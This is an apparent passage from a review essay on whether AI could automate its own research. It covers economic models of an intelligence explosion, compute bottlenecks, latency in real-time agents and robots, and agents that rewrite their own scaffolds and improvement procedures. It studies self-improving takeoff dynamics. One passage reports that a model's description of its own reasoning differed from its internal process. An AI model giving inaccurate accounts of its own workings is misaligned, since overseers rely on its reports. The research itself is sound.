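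Tadepalli also objects to counting research labour as a single quantity. That would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead treats research as a set of tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the work done on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

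An explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly and then has to wait for people to finish theirs. If capability improves without efficiency, a fixed number of AI researchers is spread over more and more tasks. In Tadepalli's model, AI never automates all the work, but an explosion can still occur if the share left to people shrinks quickly enough.

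To estimate that share, Tadepalli combines the growth of time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. This gives a capability return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The efficiency return is only 1.07, since efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold. The plausible ranges are wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

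Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and 49% of the runs ended in an explosion. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges describe disagreement among estimates and the model may be wrong. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs, which is a more robust result. The share of runs ending in an explosion also rose from 0% in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

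### Feedback through the wider economy

All of these calculations hold the stock of chips fixed, but better AI earns money, and money buys more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this feedback, along with the help that research in one sector gives to research in others. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, the point at which growth becomes infinite in the equations. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances quickly enough.

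So the economic feedback can make up for a software loop that is too weak on its own. But it works more slowly, because companies have to sell products, raise money and install machines before they can use any extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their calibration because it is slower and would require five more elasticities.

There is little evidence on those elasticities. Revenue at leading AI companies has been roughly tripling each year, but investors supply most of the money the companies spend. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. So far the feedback seems to run mainly through investors' expectations, which can rise or collapse much faster than economic output.

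### How short a cycle can get

Growth models usually treat improvement as continuous, as if a new AI system replaced the old one at every instant. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examines what happens when each improvement takes time. He shows that capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the time per improvement falls rapidly towards zero.

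If every cycle takes a year and adds the square of the current capability, capability grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite in any given year. If each cycle instead adds only one unit, but the cycles take 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, the system completes infinitely many cycles within one year and capability grows without limit. The cycles have to shrink quickly enough for this to happen, because cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, add up to an unlimited amount of time.

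Nobody expects real cycles to shrink to zero, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will literally become infinite. The result matters because it identifies what would end the most extreme phase of growth. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that training each new generation could take months, but reply that better algorithms could shorten the training runs. Ord expects the runs to reach some minimum length. A developer must also choose whether to use each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run or to produce a better model in the same time.

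A minimum cycle time would rule out a singularity but not a very fast takeoff. If the minimum were one month, a company could still go through twelve generations in a year.

### The compute objection

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. A million automated researchers with the same number of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

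How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company shifts its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. A common formula for research output R from labour L and experimental compute E, here with equal weights, is

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Suppose that L, E and R all start at 1, compute stays fixed and labour grows without limit.

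| σ | Highest possible research output |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

At σ = 0.5 the formula gives the same result as Amdahl's law when half of a process gets faster. Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the gain from twofold to sixteenfold, so even a fairly small error in measuring σ would matter a lot.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their method relies on changes in the relative price of researchers and chips. If companies hire many more researchers per chip when chips become relatively expensive, the two are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the model and got conflicting answers. According to Tadepalli, the estimates run from fixed proportions to ready substitution,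 which covers every row of the table. In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute needed for experiments, so a fixed stock of chips could run more of them each year. The benefit depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can test an idea on a model of fixed ability, each gain in efficiency frees some compute. If they have to test it at, say, a tenth of the scale of the largest training run, each test still needs as much compute as before, because developers use the efficiency gain to improve the large run rather than shrink it. Better-chosen experiments would help too, but nobody has measured by how much.

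A related objection is that algorithmic progress has depended heavily on scale, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Pretraining efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only about 1.5-fold for small ones. Much of what looks like better software may therefore have needed more hardware to work.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With 10 units of each, capability is 100. Raising algorithmic quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. If real progress worked like this, even a brilliant automated research team would soon stall without more chips. This would also undermine the calibration's figure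 of 6.5, which assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable.

They reply that researchers may have found algorithms for large models because they wanted to build large models. While compute kept growing, few people had a reason to look for methods that work best on a small budget. An AI system confined to a fixed set of chips would have that reason, and academic researchers with few chips already do some work of this kind. This is plausible, but no leading company has yet faced those conditions.

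Training data could also run short. Some researchers argue that most of what is called algorithmic progress has been progress in data. Better filtering of web text probably gives only a one-time boost. AI systems may be able to keep producing other kinds of data, such as practice tasks with automatic scoring, so this limit could loosen as they improve.

### Diminishing returns and the choice of scale

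In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist Ramez Naam draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same model, estimating that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing.

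Ordinary assumptions can produce an estimate in Naam's range. The calculation behind the 9% figure treats a fourfold uplift for engineers as a fourfold rise in research effort. But effort also includes compute, which AI agents do not multiply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. With a one-third weight on labour, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per index point. The product then falls from about 0.6 to 0.19, and the loop would have to be about five times stronger.

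Naam also sees no runaway acceleration in the record so far. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if it takes better AI just to keep progress steady, one would expect a steady trend even when AI is contributing a lot.

Whether a trend looks steady also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every few years multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by about ten each time. Progress is therefore linear in ratings but exponential in odds. The same is true of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a steady rise in points is exponential growth in capability as Cunningham and colleagues define it.

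Algorithmic efficiency is a better basis for the argument because it has a natural unit, the compute a developer saves. Halving the compute needed for a given result means the same thing on any chart. The loop's product also doesn't depend on the scale used for capability, so a disagreement over whether it is 0.2 or 0.6 is substantive.

### The missing numbers

In a note for the evaluation group METR (2026), two of the nine economists describe their calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They think an acceleration could fizzle out for several reasons, but they don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The models are more useful for identifying which facts would change the answer. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion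 occurs, while learning all five of the other inputs would remove 24%.

Outsiders have only uncertain estimates of how much compute went into models released since 2024, and they have no figures for how AI companies divide research spending between AI agents and everything else.

Companies could test how well labour replaces compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, though this would be expensive. Using AI agents as the extra labour would cost less. Companies could also ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. If managers said that extra researchers alone would add almost nothing but doubling both would add a lot, that would suggest compute is a tight bottleneck.

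Publishing the training compute of recent models would be simpler than any of these experiments. Outsiders could then check whether algorithmic efficiency is growing threefold or tenfold a year. By the economists' calculations, that difference determines whether a 9% gain per index point passes the threshold.

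## Experiments on agents that plan, act and measure themselves

Economic models describe the loop between thought and action using elasticities that nobody has measured well. Engineers can study the loop more directly by building agents and timing them. Many of their experiments test what happens when an agent's surroundings keep changing while it thinks.

### Two designs for the loop

In 2003 Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess of IBM argued in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* that computer systems should manage themselves, because they were becoming too complex for human administrators. They described a control program that monitors a system, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it, using a shared store of knowledge at each step. If a website's response time rises from 0.2 to 2 seconds, for example, the program might trace the problem to a busy database, decide to add a second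 one and start it. People set the goal, such as a maximum response time, and the program works out how to meet it.

Most language-model agents use a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing, which Yao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes out its reasoning, issues a command such as a web search, reads the result and reasons again. On a set of text-based household tasks, this method had a success rate 34 percentage points higher than agents trained by imitation or trial and error, although the model had seen only one or two worked examples.

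Kephart and Chess's control program monitors its system continuously, whereas a reason-act-observe agent normally gets new information only after it acts. This does no harm when the agent is editing a file that nobody else is changing, but a robot that works this way might spend ten seconds reasoning about a situation that ended after the first second.

### Robots with a slow planner and a fast controller

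*Ultra Instinct*, an essay by a researcher at the robot maker 1X, gives half a second as the typical time a large language model takes to produce its first token (a word or part of a word). In that time, a robot arm moving at one metre per second travels 50 cm. People decide where to move their hands and feet about ten times a second.

Robot makers deal with this by pairing a large, slow model with a small, fast one. In Figure's *Helix*, announced in February 2025, a planner with 7 billion parameters interprets camera images and instructions seven to nine times a second. It writes its latest conclusion to shared memory as a list of numbers. A controller with 80 million parameters reads the most recent list and sends new movement targets 200 times a second, without waiting for the planner to finish. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a third, still smaller model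 that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

| Part of the system | Updates per second | Distance the arm moves between updates |
|---|---|---|
| A model that thinks for half a second | 2 | 50 cm |
| Helix planner | 7 to 9 | 11 to 14 cm |
| Helix controller | 200 | 5 mm |
| Helix 02 balance layer | 1,000 | 1 mm |

Even with frequent updates, a command that is 5 milliseconds old may still follow a plan based on an older image. Figure therefore trained Helix with a time gap between the planner's inputs and the controller's, matched to the delay on the real robot, so that the controller could learn to work with slightly outdated plans.

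Other robots divide the work in similar ways. *GR00T N1* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* both pair a model that interprets the scene with one that produces movement. The humanoid in *WB-WAM* (2026) plans a short sequence of movements, carries out one second of it, then plans again from a new image. One program tracks the planned motion 50 times a second, and another sends motor commands 500 times a second. These programs can keep the robot on its planned path, but if someone moves the cup it is reaching for, the plan may stay wrong for up to a second.

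A robot has to compute its next sequence of actions while still carrying out the current one to avoid pausing between them. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) points out that waiting for each plan would work only if planning took less than one controller step, which is practically unattainable. At 50 steps a second, a step lasts 20 milliseconds.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) tested several ways of planning during movement on a real robot, first with a delay of about six steps and then with another 100 or 200 milliseconds added. With the extra delay, two versions of a rival method made the robot shake strongly enough to trigger its protective stop, a case of the oversteering that Sandberg describes. Planning more often makes a robot more responsive, but the frequent switches between plans can make its movements less stable, according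 to *React When You Need To* (2026). The paper's solution is to plan often only when the surroundings have changed significantly.

### Tests that keep running while the model thinks

Most tests of language-model agents pause the task while the model thinks. Researchers measure how much delay hurts performance by running the same tasks with and without the pause.

*Orak* (2025), a set of video-game tests, provided an early result. On a hard level of StarCraft, the models took between 20 and 99 seconds per step, and all of them scored zero once the game stopped pausing. On an easy level, every model scored perfectly with pauses, but only GPT-4o did so without them. GPT-4o was not the fastest model, so speed alone did not determine the result.

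In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) ran a more controlled test with 100 small visual games. In one, the player has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. The researchers could run each game live, slow it down or pause it, leaving everything else the same. The table shows the share of the hardest versions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed at two levels of reasoning effort.

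| Game speed | Low effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Live | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused | 58% | 75% |

At the highest effort, Astra passed 17% of the games at a quarter of normal speed and 48% at a sixteenth. Most of its live failures were therefore due to delay rather than lack of skill. The extra reasoning raised the pass rate by 17 percentage points when the game paused, but by one point when it kept running. It also raised the average cost of a live attempt from $2.76 to $4.50 and the average time from 4.3 to 7.2 minutes. One of the human authors, who had not seen the games before, passed nine out of 20 in an average of 2.2 minutes each.

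Delay can reverse the ranking of two models. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, which picks from a list of possible actions in about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused while the model responded. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

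### When more thinking lowers the score

More thinking improves a decision but delays it. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) found that larger models usually gave better answers but took longer, so the best choice for time-sensitive tasks lay between the fastest model and the most accurate one.

A simple model shows why there is a best point. Suppose that a model has a chance of 1 − e^(−t/a) of finding the right action within t seconds, and that the action has a chance of e^(−t/b) of still being useful by then. A small a means a quick thinker, and a small b means surroundings that change quickly. The chance of success is the product of the two, and it is highest when

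t = a × ln(1 + b/a)

If a and b are both one second, the best thinking time is 0.69 seconds, which gives a 25% chance of success. After three seconds the model has a 95% chance of having found the right action, but only a 5% chance of success because the action is usually too late.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, measured this trade-off in three games: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake towards food and cooking with a partner. Each game moved forward after the model produced a fixed number of tokens, whether or not it had chosen an action. An agent that reasoned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had 32,000 tokens per move, but 0.05 when it had 4,000. An agent with a strict limit on its reasoning kept up at every speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder.

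The best amount of thinking therefore depends on the difficulty of the task and how quickly the surroundings change. A fixed limit on thinking cannot suit every situation, even within one game, because a snake in open space has time to plan a route but one about to hit a wall does not.

### What faster models and chips would change

Making a model ten times faster has roughly the same effect as slowing its surroundings tenfold, so Aggarwal and Welleck's slowed games indicate what faster hardware could achieve. If Astra ran 16 times faster with no loss of skill, it might pass about 48% of the live games instead of 9%. This estimate is slightly optimistic, because slowing a game also reduces the effect of delays that faster chips would not shorten, such as sending screenshots. But those delays were below 50 milliseconds in the researchers' timing tests, while agents often take more than ten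 seconds to choose an action.

In the simple model above, faster hardware makes a smaller and leaves b unchanged.

| Speed of the model | Best thinking time | The same thinking at the original speed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 s | 0.69 s | 25% |
| 10 times faster | 0.24 s | 2.4 s | 72% |
| 100 times faster | 0.05 s | 4.6 s | 95% |

The faster model does better partly because it responds sooner and partly because it has time to think more. The second tenfold gain in speed helps less than the first, because by then the model is rarely late.

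Specialised chips, such as those made by Cerebras, can run some models at more than 1,000 tokens a second. The service that Wen and colleagues used produced about 21 tokens a second. At that rate, even their fastest setting of 4,000 tokens per move gave the agent about three minutes to think, which is too long to test quick reactions. At 1,000 tokens a second, the same reasoning would take four seconds.

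Pan and colleagues' results for models of different speeds suggest that current gains are not yet enough. Their test included two language models promoted for fast responses (DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed) and several models that only choose between listed actions.

| Model | Type | Average response time | Live score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | Language | 19.0 s | 1.5 |
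| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | Language | 7.7 s | 2.4 |
| MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed | Language | 1.6 s | 6.0 |
| StartLux 27B | Decision | 0.82 s | 16.6 |
| Jev | Decision | 0.52 s | 13.5 |
| JevK5 4B | Decision | 0.25 s | 7.4 |

Scores improve as response times fall towards one second. Below one second, speed matters less than decision quality, and the fastest model in the table scores less than half as much as StartLux 27B. These models differ in many ways besides speed, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about the effect of speed than testing one model at several speeds.

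Serving software also affects the delay. A chip can handle more requests per second by processing them in batches, but each request may then have to wait for others. *Action Chunk Scheduling for Batched Robot Policy Serving* (2026) describes this as a trade-off to manage when many robots share the same chips. The cheapest way to run a thousand agents can therefore make each of them slower.

### Acting on time without thinking faster

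Wen and colleagues found that running two models at once recovered much of the lost performance. One model reasons continuously, while the other reads its unfinished reasoning and chooses an action before each deadline. With 4,000 tokens per move, this arrangement scored 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the agent that only planned.

How the slow and fast models communicate also affects performance. In *The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026), the slow model took about 1.5 seconds to respond, long enough for a controller running 15 times a second to act 22 times. Passing the slow model's internal signals to the fast one worked at least as well as passing written notes in all eight settings tested, and raised the score in the game Ms. Pac-Man by 57%. But using signals and notes together reduced the score in another game by 96%.

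A single model can also learn to manage its own time. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two simple games. When they trained it only on games that paused while it reasoned, it lost at least 97% of its score at the highest time pressure. They then trained it on games that kept running, showed it new observations in the middle of its reasoning and gradually sped the games up. After that, it lost only 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on unfamiliar ones. Because the hardware was the same, much of the original failure came from a lack of practice under time pressure.

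Agents that can program can also, in effect, build their own fast controllers, as Figure's engineers did for their robots. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra run code, it wrote scripts that read the screen and acted without waiting for its next response. In the moving-keyboard game, a script found the keys by matching images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Astra's live pass rate rose from 9% to 31%, still far below the 75% it achieved when the games paused. This approach works less well when a script cannot reliably get the information it needs from the screen.

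### How well agents measure themselves

An agent needs reliable measurements to decide how long to think or which part of its loop to improve. Getting them without human help is an old problem. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could modify its own problem-solving rules but depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules.

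Agents also need to predict how likely an attempt is to succeed. Suppose a fix takes ten hours of chip time to test and saves 15 hours if it works. Testing it saves a net two hours on average if the chance of success is 80%, but loses two and a half if the chance is 50%, so an agent that mistakes 50% for 80% will slow itself down.

Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models could estimate fairly accurately how likely they were to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut found that every model they tested was overconfident, although most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would pass. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along.

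Models have also been poor at controlling how long they think. Wen and colleagues tried making the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 aware of its token budget, but its reasoning changed only slightly in length. Cutting the reasoning off at the limit usually left the model without a useful action. Schneider and colleagues' later results suggest that training can correct this problem, at least in simple games.

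Robots can estimate their own progress too. Helix predicts what percentage of its task it has completed, which helps it decide when to stop. Figure's announcement doesn't give the accuracy of these predictions.

A model's account of its own reasoning can also differ from what happens inside it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal process estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described carrying the one. Later that year, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey planted known concepts in models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an agent should use a timer to measure where its time goes rather than rely on its own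 description.

### What agents gain from their own measurements

Pan and colleagues tested whether an agent could improve by studying such records. GPT-6.1-sol, acting as a teacher for the faster Jev, read logs of Jev's games that recorded every response time and how old each observation was when the action took effect. Between games, the teacher tried out corrections and wrote instructions for Jev to follow, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again. After two rounds, Jev's average score had risen from 13.5 to 24.2, with no calls to the teacher during play.

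When the teacher wrote its instructions from the logs alone, Jev scored 13.1 after one round, slightly worse than before. The score was 14.1 when the teacher could also test corrections in paused games, 13.1 when Jev could instead try out the draft instructions at full speed, and 19.4 with both. In this case, measurements became useful only when the teacher could test an explanation and then check that the fast model could apply it in time.

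The researchers also adopted new instructions only if they improved the score on separate validation games. In the second round, the new instructions lowered that score in two of the six types of game, so the researchers kept the earlier instructions for those two.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) reports a less encouraging result with coding agents. The agents had four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems. In later rounds, some received no information about their previous attempt, some saw their previous code, and some saw both the code and a list of the tests it still failed. Across 1,650 runs, the type of feedback made no clear difference. The gain from each extra round also shrank towards zero, partly because the remaining problems were fewer and harder.

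A system also can't always check its work by asking copies of itself. In the same experiment, on 23 of the 55 problems, most of 30 agents from one model family failed, so a majority vote would have got those problems wrong. This supports Salvaggio's concern that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

### From response time to cycle time

Faster thinking shortens the whole cycle only if thinking takes up much of it. In Figure's demonstration of Helix 02, the robot performed 61 actions in about four minutes, or roughly four seconds per action. Its controller sends about 800 commands during each action, so doubling the command rate would not halve the time the robot takes. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that its successor, Helix 2.5, completed 56% of its household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. But *Figure新模型来了* (智东西 [Zhidongxi], 2026) reports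 that the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels in one of Figure's videos.

Live games also make the work that matters most for self-improvement look harder than it is. Code and experimental results usually stay the same while an agent studies them, so a slow answer is still correct when it arrives. Astra passed 66% of Aggarwal and Welleck's games after they changed the timing so that it didn't need to react quickly. Even an agent that monitors a week-long training run loses little if it takes 20 seconds to respond to a fault. The live results are more relevant to driving, trading and defending a network against attack.

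Most of the tests are also far simpler than real work. Pan and colleagues gave their models written descriptions of each game rather than images. Copies of GPT-6 Astra built and checked the games in Aggarwal and Welleck's test, which might have favoured Astra over other models. The human comparison in that test came from one person playing 20 games. People chose every goal and scoring rule, so none of these experiments tested whether an agent could decide for itself what was worth measuring.

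Both experiments were also short. Pan and colleagues ran two rounds of improvement and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran four, too few to show whether gains would continue over a hundred. The model that proposed the changes stayed the same throughout both experiments, so the gains could not compound.

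## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own program and memory

Giving a coding agent its own source code to work on is a simple way to test whether gains from self-improvement compound.

Ren and colleagues represent an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is its weights and Σ is its scaffold. Most of the experiments freeze θ and let the agent change Σ, so any gain comes from making better use of the same model. A few also change θ, for example to teach a model new facts or to train it for a new kind of scaffold.

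### From proofs to tests

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, set out the strictest design for a self-rewriting program. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites, but only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It then searches for a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher utility than keeping the old code. Keeping the old code includes continuing the search, so the proof also covers the option of waiting for a different rewrite.

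The machine has to ignore every improvement that it cannot prove. Some unprovable improvements will always exist, because the logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A larger obstacle in practice is that nobody can prove that a language model will fix more bugs with a better search tool, since that depends on the model's training and on the bugs.

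Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system, the DGM, keeps an archive of coding agents and repeats five steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chance and a large number of working children lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. The model reads the logs of the parent's test runs and proposes one feature to add.
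3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts ten test tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it then solves over 40% and ranks among the top two in the archive, it attempts another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the frozen model, it solved 20% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that human reviewers have confirmed are solvable. After 80 rounds of changes, the best agent solved 50%. On Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages, a separate run with a different test model raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes let the agents view selected lines, replace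 a single piece of text, and make several attempts and choose the best.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 for each new agent. The DGM worked on two agents at a time, so each one took about eight hours to make and test.

The researchers also ran versions with parts of the method removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
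| Full DGM | 50% | 38% |
| Always picks the best agent as the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, so the newest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |

When the original agent made every change, the score still rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 30 in the full DGM. Improvement in the agents making the changes therefore accounts for at most about 11 points, and some of that may be chance. The share of children that could still edit code is more direct evidence that the agents became better at changing themselves. It was 51% in the full DGM and 33% when the original agent made the changes.

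The archive mattered more, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. A change is hard to judge from its description alone. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) points to two agents that both tried to add more precise editing. One scored 23.3% and the other 40.5%.

Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original scaffold solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But the scaffold that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini raised either Claude model's score by only about one percentage point. A scaffold can therefore compensate for one model's weaknesses without helping another model much.

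### An improvement procedure that agents can edit

The DGM still used a procedure written by people, which no agent could change, to turn test logs into instructions for the parent. The DGM also relied on the tests and the self-changes needing the same skill. An agent that gets better at coding tests probably also gets better at rewriting its own code, but one that gets better at writing poetry may not.

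*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, first released in March 2026) removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which makes the changes. The meta agent can edit the whole program, including itself.

Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, doing about as well as the DGM. An editable procedure therefore gave no clear advantage in coding, where the DGM's assumption already held. The researchers then tried two other tasks.

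| Task | Starting agent | DGM | DGM with instructions adapted by people | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | 0.06 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the original DGM on both tasks. They also scored higher than a version of the DGM that people had adapted, but those differences were not statistically significant. The paper-review score overstates the gain. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, while guessing "accept" or "reject" at random would score about 0.5.

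The researchers tested whether skill at making improvements carries over by giving hyperagents from these runs an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each meta agent, so it could improve the task agent but not itself, and let it produce 50 new versions. The original meta agent produced no gain in the median run. Moving only the evolved meta agent to the new task brought a gain of 0.62, while moving only the evolved task agent brought 0.10. Most of the benefit that carried over therefore came from the procedure for making improvements. Among other things, the evolved meta agents had built tools to compare scores across versions and keep notes on what had worked.

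However, the advantage nearly disappeared in a longer test. After 200 rounds of self-improvement, meta agents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The earlier experience seems to have provided a head start rather than a higher final score. That still saves time, but it is not a loop that keeps speeding up, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

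### Improving without running the tests

Testing each new agent takes much of the DGM's time. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method called ELITE that removes these tests from the loop.

In each round, the model studies its current scaffold, suggests seven improvements and builds each one into a separate version of that scaffold. A fixed set of checks removes any version that fails to run or lacks a required part. The model then reads the remaining code, decides which features would work together and writes one new agent that combines them. The new agent replaces the current scaffold if it passes a stricter set of checks, which test whether it works but don't measure whether it performs better.

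For example, one child of a parent learned to read a command's complete output, and another learned to read the code that shows whether the command succeeded. ELITE kept both features, while a method that chose only the better child would have lost one.

The researchers compared ELITE with the DGM and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do. All three started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows averages over three runs.

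| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

The DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to choose their agents, so their high scores there partly reflect selection on those same tasks. On the other two sets they improved very little or got worse, while ELITE improved on both. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE fell further behind on SWE-bench Pro, scoring 45.6% to the DGM's 50%, but again did best on the other two sets.

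ELITE took about half an hour per round and finished 8.8 times faster than the DGM. If the rest of the work had taken the same time in both methods, testing would have accounted for about 89% of the DGM's time. This is a rough estimate, because ELITE uses some of the time it saves to compare code.

Chen and colleagues review evidence that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. ELITE's results don't necessarily contradict this, because its checks provide some outside feedback. Without these checks, the final agents averaged 59.4% on SWE-bench Pro, slightly worse than the starting agent. In another run, one of the first seven children passed the basic checks but solved only 3.3% of the tasks. The next agent avoided that failure because it combined several children. People would still have to test an agent before relying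 on it, but they could test it once at the end rather than hundreds of times along the way.

### Agents that manage their own context

An agent can also improve by changing what its model reads. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such methods as rules for choosing which text the model sees from everything the system has recorded. A sliding window shows only the most recent text, retrieval looks up relevant passages, and compaction replaces older text with a summary. A recursive model instead opens a fresh context for each smaller problem and passes back only the answer.

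For *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a scaffold that stores a long prompt outside the context window and gives the model little more than the prompt's length and instructions for reading parts of it. The model then writes code to search the prompt, split it up and call a language model on each piece. To sort 1,000 documents by topic, for example, it can write a loop that makes 1,000 calls and saves the answers in a list, without ever holding all the documents in its context window.

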